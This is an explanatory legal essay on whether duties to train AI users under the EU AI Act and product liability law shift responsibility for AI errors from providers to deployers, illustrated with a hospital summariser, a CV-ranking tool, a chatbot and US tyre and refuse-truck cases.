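# How duties to train AI users move responsibility for failures from providers to deployers

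## Providers, deployers and the ways to reduce a risk

A duty to train AI users is a legal or contractual obligation on an organisation to prepare its staff to work with an AI system, and in particular to notice when the system is wrong. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places such a duty on both the firms that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. The duty is hard to object to, but once an organisation has undertaken to teach its staff to catch errors, an error they miss can look like their failure, and the firm that built the system may have less to answer for.

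Suppose a hospital buys a tool that reads a patient's file and writes a summary for the doctor. The summaries are mostly good, but now and then one lists a drug the patient never took. The seller mentions this in the manual and advises hospitals to teach their doctors to check the listed drugs against the file. A patient then arrives with a stroke, and the summary wrongly lists a blood thinner. The doctor withholds a clot-dissolving drug because the two together can cause bleeding, and the patient never regains the use of one arm.

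The seller is the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the AI Act's definitions, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The usual term in American texts is "developer". The hospital is the deployer, the organisation "using an AI system under its authority". A hospital that commissioned its own summariser and ran it under its own name would be both.

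The doctor is the user and the patient is the affected person. The Act's list of definitions has no separate entry for either term, but it mentions affected persons in its definition of AI literacy, which means the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. The Act defines "instructions for use", the manual, as information from the provider to the deployer, and nobody is required to give the patient a manual.

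### The order of controls

Safety practitioners have long responded to workplace and machine hazards in a fixed order. They first remove hazards by design, then put safeguards around those that remain, and rely on information and training only for the remaining risk. The American workplace version is the *Hierarchy of Controls* from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and an older CDC page already presented the hierarchy as the traditional method. Its five levels begin with elimination, which removes the hazard, and substitution, which replaces it with something safer. Engineering controls, such as guards and ventilation, keep the hazard from reaching the worker. Training belongs to the fourth level, administrative controls, which change how people work and also include job rotation and rest breaks. Protective equipment, such as gloves and hard hats, comes last.

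European law gives manufacturers much the same order in three steps. Under the machinery regulation published by the Council of the EU (2023), a manufacturer must, "in the order given", eliminate hazards or minimise them through inherently safe design, take protective measures against whatever it cannot eliminate, and inform users of the remaining risks and indicate whether they need any particular training. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) sets the same priorities for medical devices, again with training in third place. A note summariser may or may not count as a medical device, but the sequence also appears in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the AI Act's rule on managing the risks of high-risk systems, the category with the Act's strictest product requirements.

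For the hospital's tool, the first step could be to have the software copy the list of medicines from the prescribing record instead of composing it. A safeguard would automatically compare every drug in the summary with the file and hold back any without a match. The provider in the example took only the third step, which consists of the paragraph in the manual and the course for doctors.

The workplace hierarchy applies to employers as well as equipment makers, so the hospital also has choices near the top of the list. It could switch off the medicines section or buy a different product. CDC notes that elimination and substitution are hard to fit into an existing process, and that a good time for them is when an employer is selecting new equipment, which for the hospital means before it signs the contract.

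The measures are ranked in this order mostly because they differ in how far they depend on people doing the right thing every time. The upper levels work "without significant human interaction", in CDC's phrase, while training and protective equipment need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. An automatic check runs the same way on the first summary of the day and the four-hundredth, but a doctor does not check so consistently. In *Safety Warnings*, the legal scholar Karnaukh (2026) likewise argues that product warnings help users who are paying attention, but that many injuries come from a slip, a reflex or a moment's forgetfulness, which built-in safety features exist to guard against.

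Some made-up numbers may help. Say 1 summary in 200 contains a false drug and the hospital produces 400 summaries a day, so two false entries appear daily. If trained doctors catch nine in ten, one gets past them every five days, and only for as long as they keep up that rate. An automatic check that also catches nine in ten does no better on paper. But it doesn't wear off, new staff don't have to learn it, and the provider builds it once for every hospital that bought the tool. The doctors can then look at whatever the check lets through. If their misses have nothing to do with the software's misses, one false drug survives both every fifty days. (That "if" is a big one. Doctors who know about the check may look less hard.)

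There is also evidence for this order. The review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* covered 100 studies of 120 interventions and found that engineering controls, which it took to include elimination and substitution, reduced accidents more than other approaches, especially when they did not depend on workers deciding to use them. Programmes that combined several measures also did well, especially when they included engineering controls. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, and they dealt with workplace accidents, which are very different from a misread summary. I expect the direction of the result to carry over to AI tools better than its size.

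The order still allows training. Manufacturers of medical devices must reduce risks "as far as possible", which under the regulation means without worsening the balance of benefit against risk. A summariser that left out all medicines would never list a false one, but it would be of little use to a doctor treating a stroke. Safeguards can also be bad. A check that interrupted doctors all day over spelling variants would not meet the CDC's description of a good engineering control, which needs little action from the user and does not make the work harder.

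Training can also complement design. People need it to operate the safeguards correctly, and the CDC considers administrative controls useful while an employer is putting better ones in place. Training is a stopgap if a hospital has its doctors double-check medicines for three months until the provider delivers a fix, but not if they are still doing so three years later with no fix on the way.

### Defects and over-reliance

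The order of controls covers what to do before an accident. Product liability law applies afterwards and decides when the maker of a product must pay for the harm it causes. American courts sort defects into three types. A manufacturing defect occurs when one unit departs from its intended design, like the single bottle that explodes in a waitress's hand. A design defect is present in every unit because the intended design is itself unreasonably dangerous. A warning defect occurs when a product is soundly designed and made but lacks adequate instructions or warnings about a danger its users would not otherwise know of. EU law instead has a single standard, the safety that people are entitled to expect, though Karnaukh reports that the American categories influence European courts in practice.

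Every copy of the tool has the same tendency to make errors like the false blood thinner, so the error is not a manufacturing defect unless something went wrong with that one hospital's copy, such as a corrupted installation. The dispute will therefore be over whether it is a warning defect or a design defect. A clearer manual can cure a warning defect, but the cure for a design defect is a different tool, and the legal test for a design defect depends largely on whether a safer design was feasible at acceptable cost when the provider sold this one.

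Providers can reply that a competent doctor checks the output, but automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, weakens that reply. The EU AI Act names this bias in Article 14, which covers human oversight, meaning supervision of a system by people who can understand, override or stop it. The problem is much older than current AI. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that it is well documented in aviation and lists causes including tiredness, workload, the difficulty of the task, the user's training and the way the interface presents information.

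Training is one item on that list. The provider controls the interface and the manual, while the hospital controls the workload and the working environment, so a course on over-reliance leaves most of the causes unchanged. If the summary lists a drug by mistake, in the same type as the correct ones and with no link back to the file, a well-trained doctor has no more information than an untrained one until she opens the file. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias may also lead people to discount a system's output too heavily. A doctor whose training has taught her to distrust the medicines section may strike out a drug that the patient does take.

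The machinery regulation requires emergency stops to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". The same principle fits a doctor's power to overrule the summary, which is a kind of emergency stop and works only if she has a reason to use it.

### What a training duty can move

Someone who complains that training "shifts responsibility" onto the deployer may mean the legal duty to act, liability for damage, blame and discipline, or the daily work of checking. In the hospital, each of these can shift without the others.

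The legal duty to act covers what a party must do whether or not anyone gets hurt. Legislators can change this duty separately, and in 2026 they did. The AI Act used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the new wording. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The legislators explained in the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of provider and deployer and added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. The amendment made the hospital's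 duty lighter but did not change the tool's error rate or how much the doctors had to check.

Liability for damage determines who pays the patient. Suppose the contract of sale obliges the hospital to reimburse the provider for any claim over the medicines section. The hospital then bears the cost, but nobody's duties under the AI Act change. The patient can still sue the provider because the patient did not sign the contract.

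Karnaukh explains that under the EU's product liability directive, an injured person who carelessly disregarded an adequate warning may receive less in damages, even though the product remains defective. But in the hospital, the doctor received the warning and the patient was injured. Because the patient did not disregard a warning, a provider that wants to pay less has to argue about someone else's conduct.

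Blame and discipline can shift to particular people even when financial liability does not. Suppose the hospital adds a box to the screen for the doctor to confirm that she has checked the summary. After the stroke case, her confirmation is on record, along with her certificate from the training course. She may face a disciplinary hearing even if the provider still owes the patient damages. Ticking the box takes only a second, so it is not evidence that anyone checks more than before.

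At three minutes each, checking 400 summaries a day takes twenty hours of doctors' time, which the hospital pays for on top of the price of the tool. Machinery law treats this kind of burden as partly a design problem. The Council of the EU text lists "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and avoiding a work rate set by the machine among the ergonomic principles that manufacturers must take into account. If a hospital doubles the number of summaries per shift, doctors will have to spend more time checking or, more likely, will check each summary less thoroughly, even though no law or contract has changed.

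The four can also move in opposite directions. A court might order the provider to compensate the patient in full, but the doctors would still have to compare drug lists. Or the provider might repair the tool and end most of the checking, while the doctor from that night still faces a hearing.

The question about a training duty is whether it deals with a risk that nobody could design out or excuses a failure to design one out. For the hospital, the answer depends on whether the provider could have built a reliable check against the file when it sold the tool, what the check would have cost, and how many real drugs it would have held back by mistake. The doctor and the patient are badly placed to find this out. If no workable check existed, teaching doctors to look was the right advice. If the provider could have built one in a few weeks, the hospital is spending twenty hours a day to make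 up for the provider's decision not to.

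## The EU AI Act's division of duties

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to deal with risks by design before they turn to information and training for users. Article 26 then requires deployers of those systems to train the people who oversee them. The Act's other training duty, Article 4, has no such design rule attached. It covers almost every organisation that supplies AI or uses it at work, and concerns the general AI literacy of its staff. Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025, while the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

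### How the literacy duty changed

The original duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy covered an organisation's own staff and anyone else who operated AI on its behalf. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a 2025 set of questions and answers, included contractors, service providers and sometimes clients in the second group. It said that employers did not have to measure what their staff knew or obtain certificates, and could simply keep an internal record of the training. But it warned that asking staff to read the instructions for use might in many cases be "ineffective and insufficient". A company whose employees used ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text had to tell them about specific risks such as hallucination, a chatbot's tendency to produce plausible but false statements.

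In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop this duty. Under its Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to reduce the regulatory burden, the Commission and the member states would promote AI literacy, and organisations would no longer have to ensure it. The European Parliament's research service reported in March 2026 that the Commission expected the changes to the AI Act to save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, with just over half of that, €222.75 million, coming from the literacy change. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical.

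The EU's data protection bodies opposed the change in a joint opinion, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, also opposed it. The Standing Committee of European Doctors wanted providers and deployers to keep the duty to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, although doctors are among the users who would have to take the training. A training duty can protect users as well as burden them. A doctor who misses an error may be blamed whether or not the hospital trained her, but if the hospital had a duty to do so, she can at least ask what it did to prepare her.

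The two legislative bodies then took different positions, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard compared in March 2026. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, accepted the Commission's plan to move the duty to public authorities and added a paragraph pointing to the separate training and competence duties for high-risk systems. The Parliament put a duty back on organisations but softened it, so they would have to support improvements in literacy rather than ensure it. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, members adopted the whole set of amendments by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

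*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text, is close to the Parliament's version and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It includes the lighter duty to support AI literacy without guaranteeing a particular level. It also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply and the European Artificial Intelligence Board to recommend common objectives. In the recitals, the legislators wrote that literacy should be a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions".

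A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the new duty as an obligation of means, as opposed to a purely voluntary model. An obligation of means is a duty to make a proper effort rather than to achieve a result. The old duty was already partly of this kind, since organisations had to do only their best. The main difference is that an authority could previously examine whether a firm's recruiters knew enough to use its software, but can now examine only whether the firm took measures suited to its recruiters and the way they use the software. If the firm ran a sensible course, it has probably complied even if half the recruiters learned little.

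### Enforcement without an EU fine

The Act sets maximum fines for a list of breaches, and Article 4 is not on the list. Cabral (2025), writing before the amendment, found it strange for the Act to create an obligation without a corresponding fine, and the omission remains in the amended text that Osborne Clarke published. A deployer that breaches Article 26, by contrast, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems. (For small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower.)

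Article 4 still has legal force. Article 99(1) requires member states to set penalties for infringements of the Act in general, so a country can punish a breach of Article 4 under its own law. Cabral warned that countries could therefore treat breaches differently. National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules, supervise the duty and were due to begin enforcing it in August 2026. In its 2025 guidance, the European Commission said that sanctions must be proportionate and might be more likely where there was proof that a lack of training had caused an incident.

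If authorities follow that guidance, they will mostly look at training after something has gone wrong. An investigator acting under Article 4 will ask what the employer taught its staff. The article also requires the provider to support the AI literacy of its own staff, but it does not cover whether the provider could have prevented the error.

Article 4 gives an injured person little direct help, because the Act creates no right to compensation and they have to sue under national law. Cabral expected courts to be reluctant to link a literacy failure to specific damage. The duty can still influence a lawsuit. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, the German regulator's guidance on the amended article, warns that organisations with too little AI literacy may be in breach of a duty of care, particularly if harm results. It recommends that they document their training measures, including content,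 duration and participants.

Such records can protect the employer by showing that it ran the course. Like the doctor's certificate in the hospital example, they can also count against the employee who missed the error. The duty may therefore affect who pays and whom the employer disciplines, even though it carries no EU fine.

### The duties for high-risk systems

A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale, as some medical devices and machines do. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment. Providers can avoid the Annex III classification if their system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. That exception never applies to systems that profile people, and software that evaluates job applicants from their CVs normally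 profiles them.

Suppose a provider sells a CV-ranking tool that marks applicants down for career gaps, which unintentionally disadvantages parents and people who have been ill. An employer receives 1,000 applications for a post, and its recruiter reads the top 50. Because of the flaw, 40 good candidates are among the other 950.

Under Article 9, the provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and address them first through design, then safeguards, then information. The remaining risk must be acceptable. Article 9(5) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks by design "in as far as technically feasible", and to provide safeguards and deployer training only where appropriate. Training is therefore partly the provider's job, and an employer could reasonably ask the provider to run it.

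For the CV tool, the provider could remove career gaps from the score or retrain the model so that they stop mattering. A safeguard could show the recruiter 50 random applications from the rejected pile. On average, these would include about two of the 40 wrongly rejected candidates, which might reveal the pattern but would leave most of the 40 without an interview. A warning and a training course would help even less, because however well the recruiter learned to spot errors in the 50 top-ranked applications she reads, she would never see the one the software ranked 600th.

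Article 15 adds a duty that does not depend on the user's skill. The system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and maintain it throughout its life, and it must be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise from its interaction with people. The provider may achieve this resilience through technical redundancy, such as a backup that takes over when the main component fails. The word "appropriate" is open to interpretation, but a provider could not satisfy Article 15 just by offering users a training course.

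Article 13 requires providers to state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy they have tested and any known circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe foreseeable uses that could create risks and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups of people. A manual containing only the warning "results may contain errors" would fall well short of this. If the provider knows that the tool treats people returning from parental leave badly, it should disclose this in the manual, and the employer can then decide not to buy the tool.

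Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

Article 26 requires the employer to use the system according to the instructions and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Cabral points out that these overseers need deeper knowledge of the particular system than Article 4 requires of ordinary staff. Knowledge alone is not enough, because a recruiter who has taken the course but is not allowed to overrule the ranking lacks authority, and one with ten minutes for 1,000 applications arguably lacks support. The employer must also monitor the system. If the employer has reason to think that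 even correct use may create a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

The employer's report can return responsibility for the problem to the provider. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider its system in breach of the Act must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. If the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, the provider must also immediately investigate the causes. If the design itself fell short of Article 9 or 15, the provider could not resolve the problem just by changing the training course. But a single wrong ranking would not trigger the duty to correct, because even a compliant system makes some mistakes.

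The 2026 amendment delayed all these rules, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For the CV tool, the literacy duty will therefore have applied for 34 months before the provider has to follow the design-first order. If the hospital's note summariser is a high-risk medical device, the gap will be eight months longer.

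The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market at the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The condition about design changes gives providers a reason to avoid thorough redesigns. The provider of an old CV tool could add a warning about a flaw to the manual and remain outside the rules, but a thorough redesign to remove the flaw could bring the tool under them. A small repair would probably not count as a significant change.

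### Three openings for a shift

Once the high-risk rules apply, their general order favours the affected person, but three provisions could still let a provider leave more of the work to the deployer.

Under Article 9(3), the provider has to manage only the risks that it can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by providing adequate technical information. If an employer gives one recruiter four people's work, the provider can say that no change to the software would solve the resulting over-reliance. This is partly right, since the provider does not set the employer's staffing. But the provider does decide whether the screen shows a bare score or the reasons for it, and whether a recruiter can reject 200 people with one click. These choices can also cause over-reliance, whatever the recruiter's workload.

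The word "reasonably" in Article 9(3) matters more, because a provider could use it to argue that a feasible but very expensive fix is not reasonable. Article 9(5) looks strict by itself because it refers to what is technically feasible and does not mention cost. Providers of recruitment systems are also the first to judge what is reasonable, because under Article 43 they assess their own conformity without an outside body.

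Providers could also use the end of Article 9(5) to shift responsibility to deployers. When reducing risks from the use of a system, the provider must consider the deployer's technical knowledge, experience and education, and "the training to be expected by the deployer". A provider might read this as permission to do less, because trained recruiters will notice odd rankings. But it can equally be read as requiring the provider to do more, because most recruiters have no background in statistics and a provider that duly considers this should build a tool they can use safely. The provision's stated aim is to eliminate or reduce risks, which favours the second reading.

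The amendment to Article 4 strengthens that reading, probably unintentionally. When employers had to ensure sufficient literacy, a provider could say that it expected sufficiently literate users. Employers no longer have to guarantee any particular level, so a provider has less reason to assume one. It can still rely to some extent on the trained overseers under Article 26, but it should not assume that every user is one of them.

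Article 14(3) gives providers the most room to shift oversight work to deployers. A provider can build oversight measures into the system when that is technically feasible, identify measures suitable for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider of a hiring system could therefore build in little and write in the manual that a second recruiter should reread a tenth of the rejected applications. For a post with 950 rejections, the employer would have to pay someone to read 95 more CVs. Article 26(3) lets the employer organise its own resources for this work, but the employer still has to get it done.

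Under Article 14(2), however, oversight should prevent or minimise risks, "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements". Human oversight is therefore mainly a response to residual risk, the risk left after design changes and safeguards. A provider that proposes rereading to solve the career-gap problem would have to explain why the problem persists. If it never tried to change the scoring, it has not met its duty under Article 9(5), and possibly Article 15, and rereading does not make up for that. Because "in particular" is weaker than "only", Article 14(2) does not by itself forbid oversight of a risk the provider could have removed, and the duty to remove that risk comes from Article 9.

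A provider may also try to redefine the error as the user's misuse. The Act's definition of a system's intended purpose includes the conditions of use that the provider specifies in its instructions. If the manual requires the recruiter to verify every ranking, a recruiter who skips the check is arguably using the system outside its intended purpose. The Act limits this move because the provider must also evaluate "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers departures from the intended purpose that result from foreseeable human behaviour. Few things are more foreseeable than a busy person who stops checking a tool that is usually right. (The drafting is untidy here. One clause of Article 9 ties the provider's measures only to risks in intended use, while Article 9(5) refers to all the risks the provider has identified and evaluated.)

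Under Article 82, an authority that finds a risk in a high-risk system can require measures even if the system complies with the Act. The demand goes to "the relevant operator", a term that covers both providers and deployers. The authority could require a change to the CV tool, a change in how the employer uses it, or both.

### The same training duty without the design rule

Now suppose the employer's analysts use a general chatbot to draft market reports. One report contains an invented sales figure, and a manager closes a branch because of it. The analysts had taken a course on hallucination, but the invented figure looked no different from the real ones around it.

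Article 4 applies to this use. The Commission gives a similar example, of staff writing advertisements with ChatGPT, and the Bundesnetzagentur confirms that the amended duty covers general-purpose systems such as chatbots. Cabral reads Article 4 more narrowly. He concludes that the duty cannot apply to systems for which the Act creates no rights or obligations, because the definition of AI literacy refers to people's rights and obligations under the Act. Even on his reading, Article 4 would probably cover the chatbot, because the Act has transparency rules for systems that interact with people. The disagreement matters more for a system such as an internal forecasting tool.

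Drafting a market report is not a high-risk use, however, so Articles 9, 13, 14, 15, 20 and 26 do not apply.

| Duty | CV-ranking tool | Chatbot used for market reports |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff literacy (Article 4) | Provider and employer | Provider and employer |
| Reduce risks by design before relying on training (Article 9(5)) | Provider, from December 2027 | No one |
| State tested accuracy in the instructions (Articles 13 and 15) | Provider, from December 2027 | No one |
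| Assign trained overseers with authority (Article 26) | Employer, from December 2027 | No one |
| Correct or withdraw a system that breaches the high-risk rules (Article 20) | Provider, from December 2027 | No one |

The chatbot's provider could perhaps have linked each figure to a source, or marked figures that did not appear in the analysts' documents. Article 4 does not require it to consider either measure. The Act's rules for the general-purpose models on which chatbots run include another duty to inform. Cabral notes that model providers must give firms that build systems on their models enough information to meet the firms' own literacy duties. Providers of the most capable models must also manage systemic risks, but these are large-scale harms and do not include a single false figure in a market report.

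This gap exists because a chatbot has too many uses for its provider to foresee, and the full high-risk rules would be a heavy burden for software that mostly helps people write emails. The employer knows that a branch depends on the figure and can require someone to check it. But the provider knows more about how often the chatbot invents figures, and only the provider can change how the chatbot presents them. For this use, the AI Act gives the employer a training duty and leaves any improvement of the chatbot to the provider's own judgement, its customers' demands and other laws, such as the Product Liability Directive where a defect causes a kind of damage it covers.

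### When a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 can move all of the provider's duties to the deployer. This happens if the deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies one. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not plan for it and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. An employer that retrains the CV tool on its own past hiring decisions may well be making such a modification. The deployer also becomes a provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

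That last rule applies if the employer sets up its general chatbot to rank applicants, because this turns a drafting aid into a recruitment system, like the CV tool. The employer then takes on all of a provider's duties, including reducing risk by design, for a model whose inner workings it probably cannot alter. The chatbot company is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must still cooperate by supplying technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The amended Act enforces this duty with fines.

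But the duty to cooperate does not apply if the original provider "has clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer with a provider's duties but without the help it needs to meet them. That employer would be wise not to rank applicants with the chatbot, which may be what the legislators wanted. If it used a tool built for ranking applicants instead, the tool's provider would have to do the design work.

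The Act is less clear about a recruiter who, without telling anyone, pastes a stack of CVs into the chatbot and asks for the best ten. Article 25 applies to a party that modifies the intended purpose, but its wording does not settle whether one employee's brief, unapproved use is enough. The Commission has to issue guidelines on the article. In the meantime, training is a good control for this risk. The chatbot company may not be able to tell a recruiter's request from a job-seeker's request for help with her own CV, but the employer can teach its recruiters not to use the chatbot this way and can block such use on its network.

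### The dispute over the split

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), analysed the Commission's original proposal against the background of EU product safety law, in which the maker carries most of the duties. The draft placed comparatively few duties on "users", its word for deployers. Their analysis is now mainly of historical interest, because legislators added Article 4 and the duty to assign trained overseers before adopting the Act in 2024. They kept the provider's design duty, so the changes added to deployers' duties without reducing those of providers.

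Alessandro Mantelero, a legal scholar who works on fundamental rights impact assessments, sees the final arrangement as a shared burden in which each party deals with the risks it controls. This describes the high-risk rules fairly well. The provider controls how the CV tool scores a career gap, and the employer controls how long the recruiter has to read and whether she may disagree with the ranking. On this view, a training duty for the employer does not reduce the provider's responsibility, because the two deal with different parts of the risk. The principle explains the chatbot case less well. The provider has most of the control over invented figures, but the Act's only duty aimed at the analysts' use of them is to support AI literacy.

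Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the split for a different reason. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and they doubt that awareness is enough. They argue that the focus on providers does not adequately address the causes of over-reliance in the system's design and in the setting where people use it. They also question whether an authority could enforce a duty about overseers' awareness. For example, a provider could display a banner above every ranking, reminding recruiters not to trust it too much. It would then be hard to prove that the recruiters were unaware of the bias, or that the banner had changed any of their decisions.

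Their remedy is for technical standards to draw on research into how people work with AI, and for both providers and deployers to be held to account. Article 9 already supports part of this, because it requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics they have defined in advance. The provider of the CV tool could plant known errors in a set of rankings, give them to trained recruiters with a normal workload and count how many they catch. If the recruiters miss most of them, the provider can hardly argue that training makes the remaining risk acceptable, and it has to revisit the design.

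## Whether a warning can make up for an unsafe design

The AI Act gives an injured person no right to compensation, so the patient who lost the use of an arm because a summary listed the wrong drug might sue the provider under product liability law. The provider's obvious defence is the warning in its manual. Under both EU and American law, that defence will usually fail if the provider could reasonably have built a safer tool. The outcome then depends largely on what counts as a safer tool and who has to prove that one was possible.

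### The safety people are entitled to expect

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for the harm their defective products cause, whether or not they were careless. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts apply this test from the point of view of the general public, and consider the product's design, labelling and instructions, its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. As Karnaukh explains, they decide how much safety people ought to expect, which may be more than an industry currently delivers, so the provider could not avoid liability just by showing that every summariser on the market invents drugs at about the same rate.

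Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The directive's recitals, the explanations that precede its articles, give the example of a machine user who loses concentration. A doctor who skims the last summary of a long shift is in much the same position.

Under Recital 31 of the directive, warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe", and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The word "otherwise" makes this difficult to apply, because labelling and instructions help determine whether a product is defective in the first place. A warning can therefore help to make a product safe enough. For example, a strong drain cleaner may be as safe as anyone can expect if it comes with clear instructions, but not if it is sold in an unmarked bottle. Recital 31 only rules out using a warning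 to make up for a product that falls short anyway, and the directive contains no method for distinguishing the drain cleaner from a badly designed product with a good label.

### What the directive covers

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the published date of 9 December.) Older products stay under the previous directive, from 1985. But if an update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the law treats it as a new product from the date of the modification. A provider that replaces the model inside an old summariser may therefore bring the tool under the new rules, if the change affects the tool's performance in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and makes it more dangerous.

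Under the directive, software is a product however it is supplied, including by online subscription, and AI providers count as manufacturers. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside commercial activity. It also excludes information, so nobody can use it to sue over the contents of an e-book. A provider might argue that a blood thinner wrongly listed in a summary is just incorrect information. The patient's better answer is that the claim concerns the software that produced the entry, and the recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". Still, the directive does not expressly settle the point for systems that output only text.

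Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, or loss of data that is not used for work. The injury to the patient's arm qualifies. The good candidates whom the CV-ranking tool rejected could not claim, because discrimination does not by itself trigger liability. The company that closed a branch because of a chatbot's invented sales figure could not claim either, both because it is a company and because pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or property damage, is not covered on its own. The candidates and the company would have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination or contracts.

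### The American rule on warnings

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. The American Law Institute, a private legal body, summarises it in volumes called Restatements, which courts may adopt or ignore. Under comment j, a note in the 1965 Restatement, a seller who gave a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", and a product that was safe for anyone who followed the warning was not defective. Under that rule, the summariser's provider would have a strong defence, because a doctor who compared every drug with the file would have found the error.

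The Institute completed a new Restatement for product cases in 1997, and its drafters called comment j "unfortunate language". Silverglate's *The Restatement (Third) of Torts* describes the result as a shift of emphasis from warnings towards safer design. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and omitting it leaves the product "not reasonably safe". Section 2(c) applies a similar test to missing or inadequate warnings. Under comment l, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a risk out must do so, and may not rely on a warning that leaves "a significant residuum" of the risk. If no such design is possible, an adequate warning will normally be enough.

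Silverglate points out that the change also made things harder for injured people, who now have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The 1965 text did not require this. Keating argues in *Is the Third Restatement of Design Defect a Defective Product?* (2024) that courts were deeply divided on the question and still are, and that the Institute presented its own choice between two kinds of liability as a summary of existing law.

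The result therefore varies by state. The Texas Legislature requires claimants to prove that there was a safer alternative. In California, as Karnaukh describes, a claimant can win by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This difference matters a lot to someone suing over a model that only its provider can inspect.

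### A refuse truck and a tyre

In October 1970 Leslie Uloth, a labourer for the town of Amesbury, was collecting rubbish and started the blade that packs it into the truck. He heard the engine grow louder, assumed the truck was about to move and leapt onto the rear step. He lost his balance, and the descending blade severed his foot. The two companies he sued argued that the machine had worked as intended, that the danger was obvious and that a designer's main duty is to warn.

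Justice Abrams (1978), in *Uloth v. City Tank Corp*, rejected these arguments for the highest court in Massachusetts. She wrote that warnings do not prevent injuries from instinct, forgetfulness or a moment's inattention, and that some workers must either use a dangerous machine or leave the job. If a slight change in design would prevent a serious injury, the designer cannot escape liability simply by warning of the danger. Uloth had presented evidence that several design changes would have reduced the danger without making the machine much less efficient. The companies were held liable for the design even though the jury had found no negligent failure to warn.

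As its own precaution, the town tried to provide basic on-the-job training by pairing each inexperienced loader with someone who knew the truck. On that day a regular crew member fell ill and Uloth volunteered to replace him. Uloth had never operated the blade's lever before that morning, and his partner had been in the job for one week. A guard over the blade would have been in place regardless of who was working.

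The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) is a harder case, because the injured man had seen a very good warning. Roberto Martinez, who had changed about a thousand tyres, was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel when the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre, with a picture of a worker flying through the air, warned against this mismatch and against leaning over a tyre during inflation. Martinez was leaning over the tyre, but he believed that the sizes matched because a 16-inch tyre had just come off the same wheel.

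The explosion started in the bead, the ring of steel wire that holds a tyre to its rim. Goodrich's bead had a splice that was prone to break during fitting. Other manufacturers used a thicker single wire, wound by computer, which did not have this weak point, and a Goodrich representative testified that a tyre with that bead would not have exploded. The technology for this design was widely available by 1975, and three competitors had adopted the design by 1982. Goodrich began using it in some tyres in 1991, a year after it made the one that injured Martinez.

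The court upheld the finding against Goodrich five to four, so the company had to pay about $4.1 million in compensation plus interest. The majority refused to follow comment j and treated the warning as one factor for the jury to weigh, along with the safer design.

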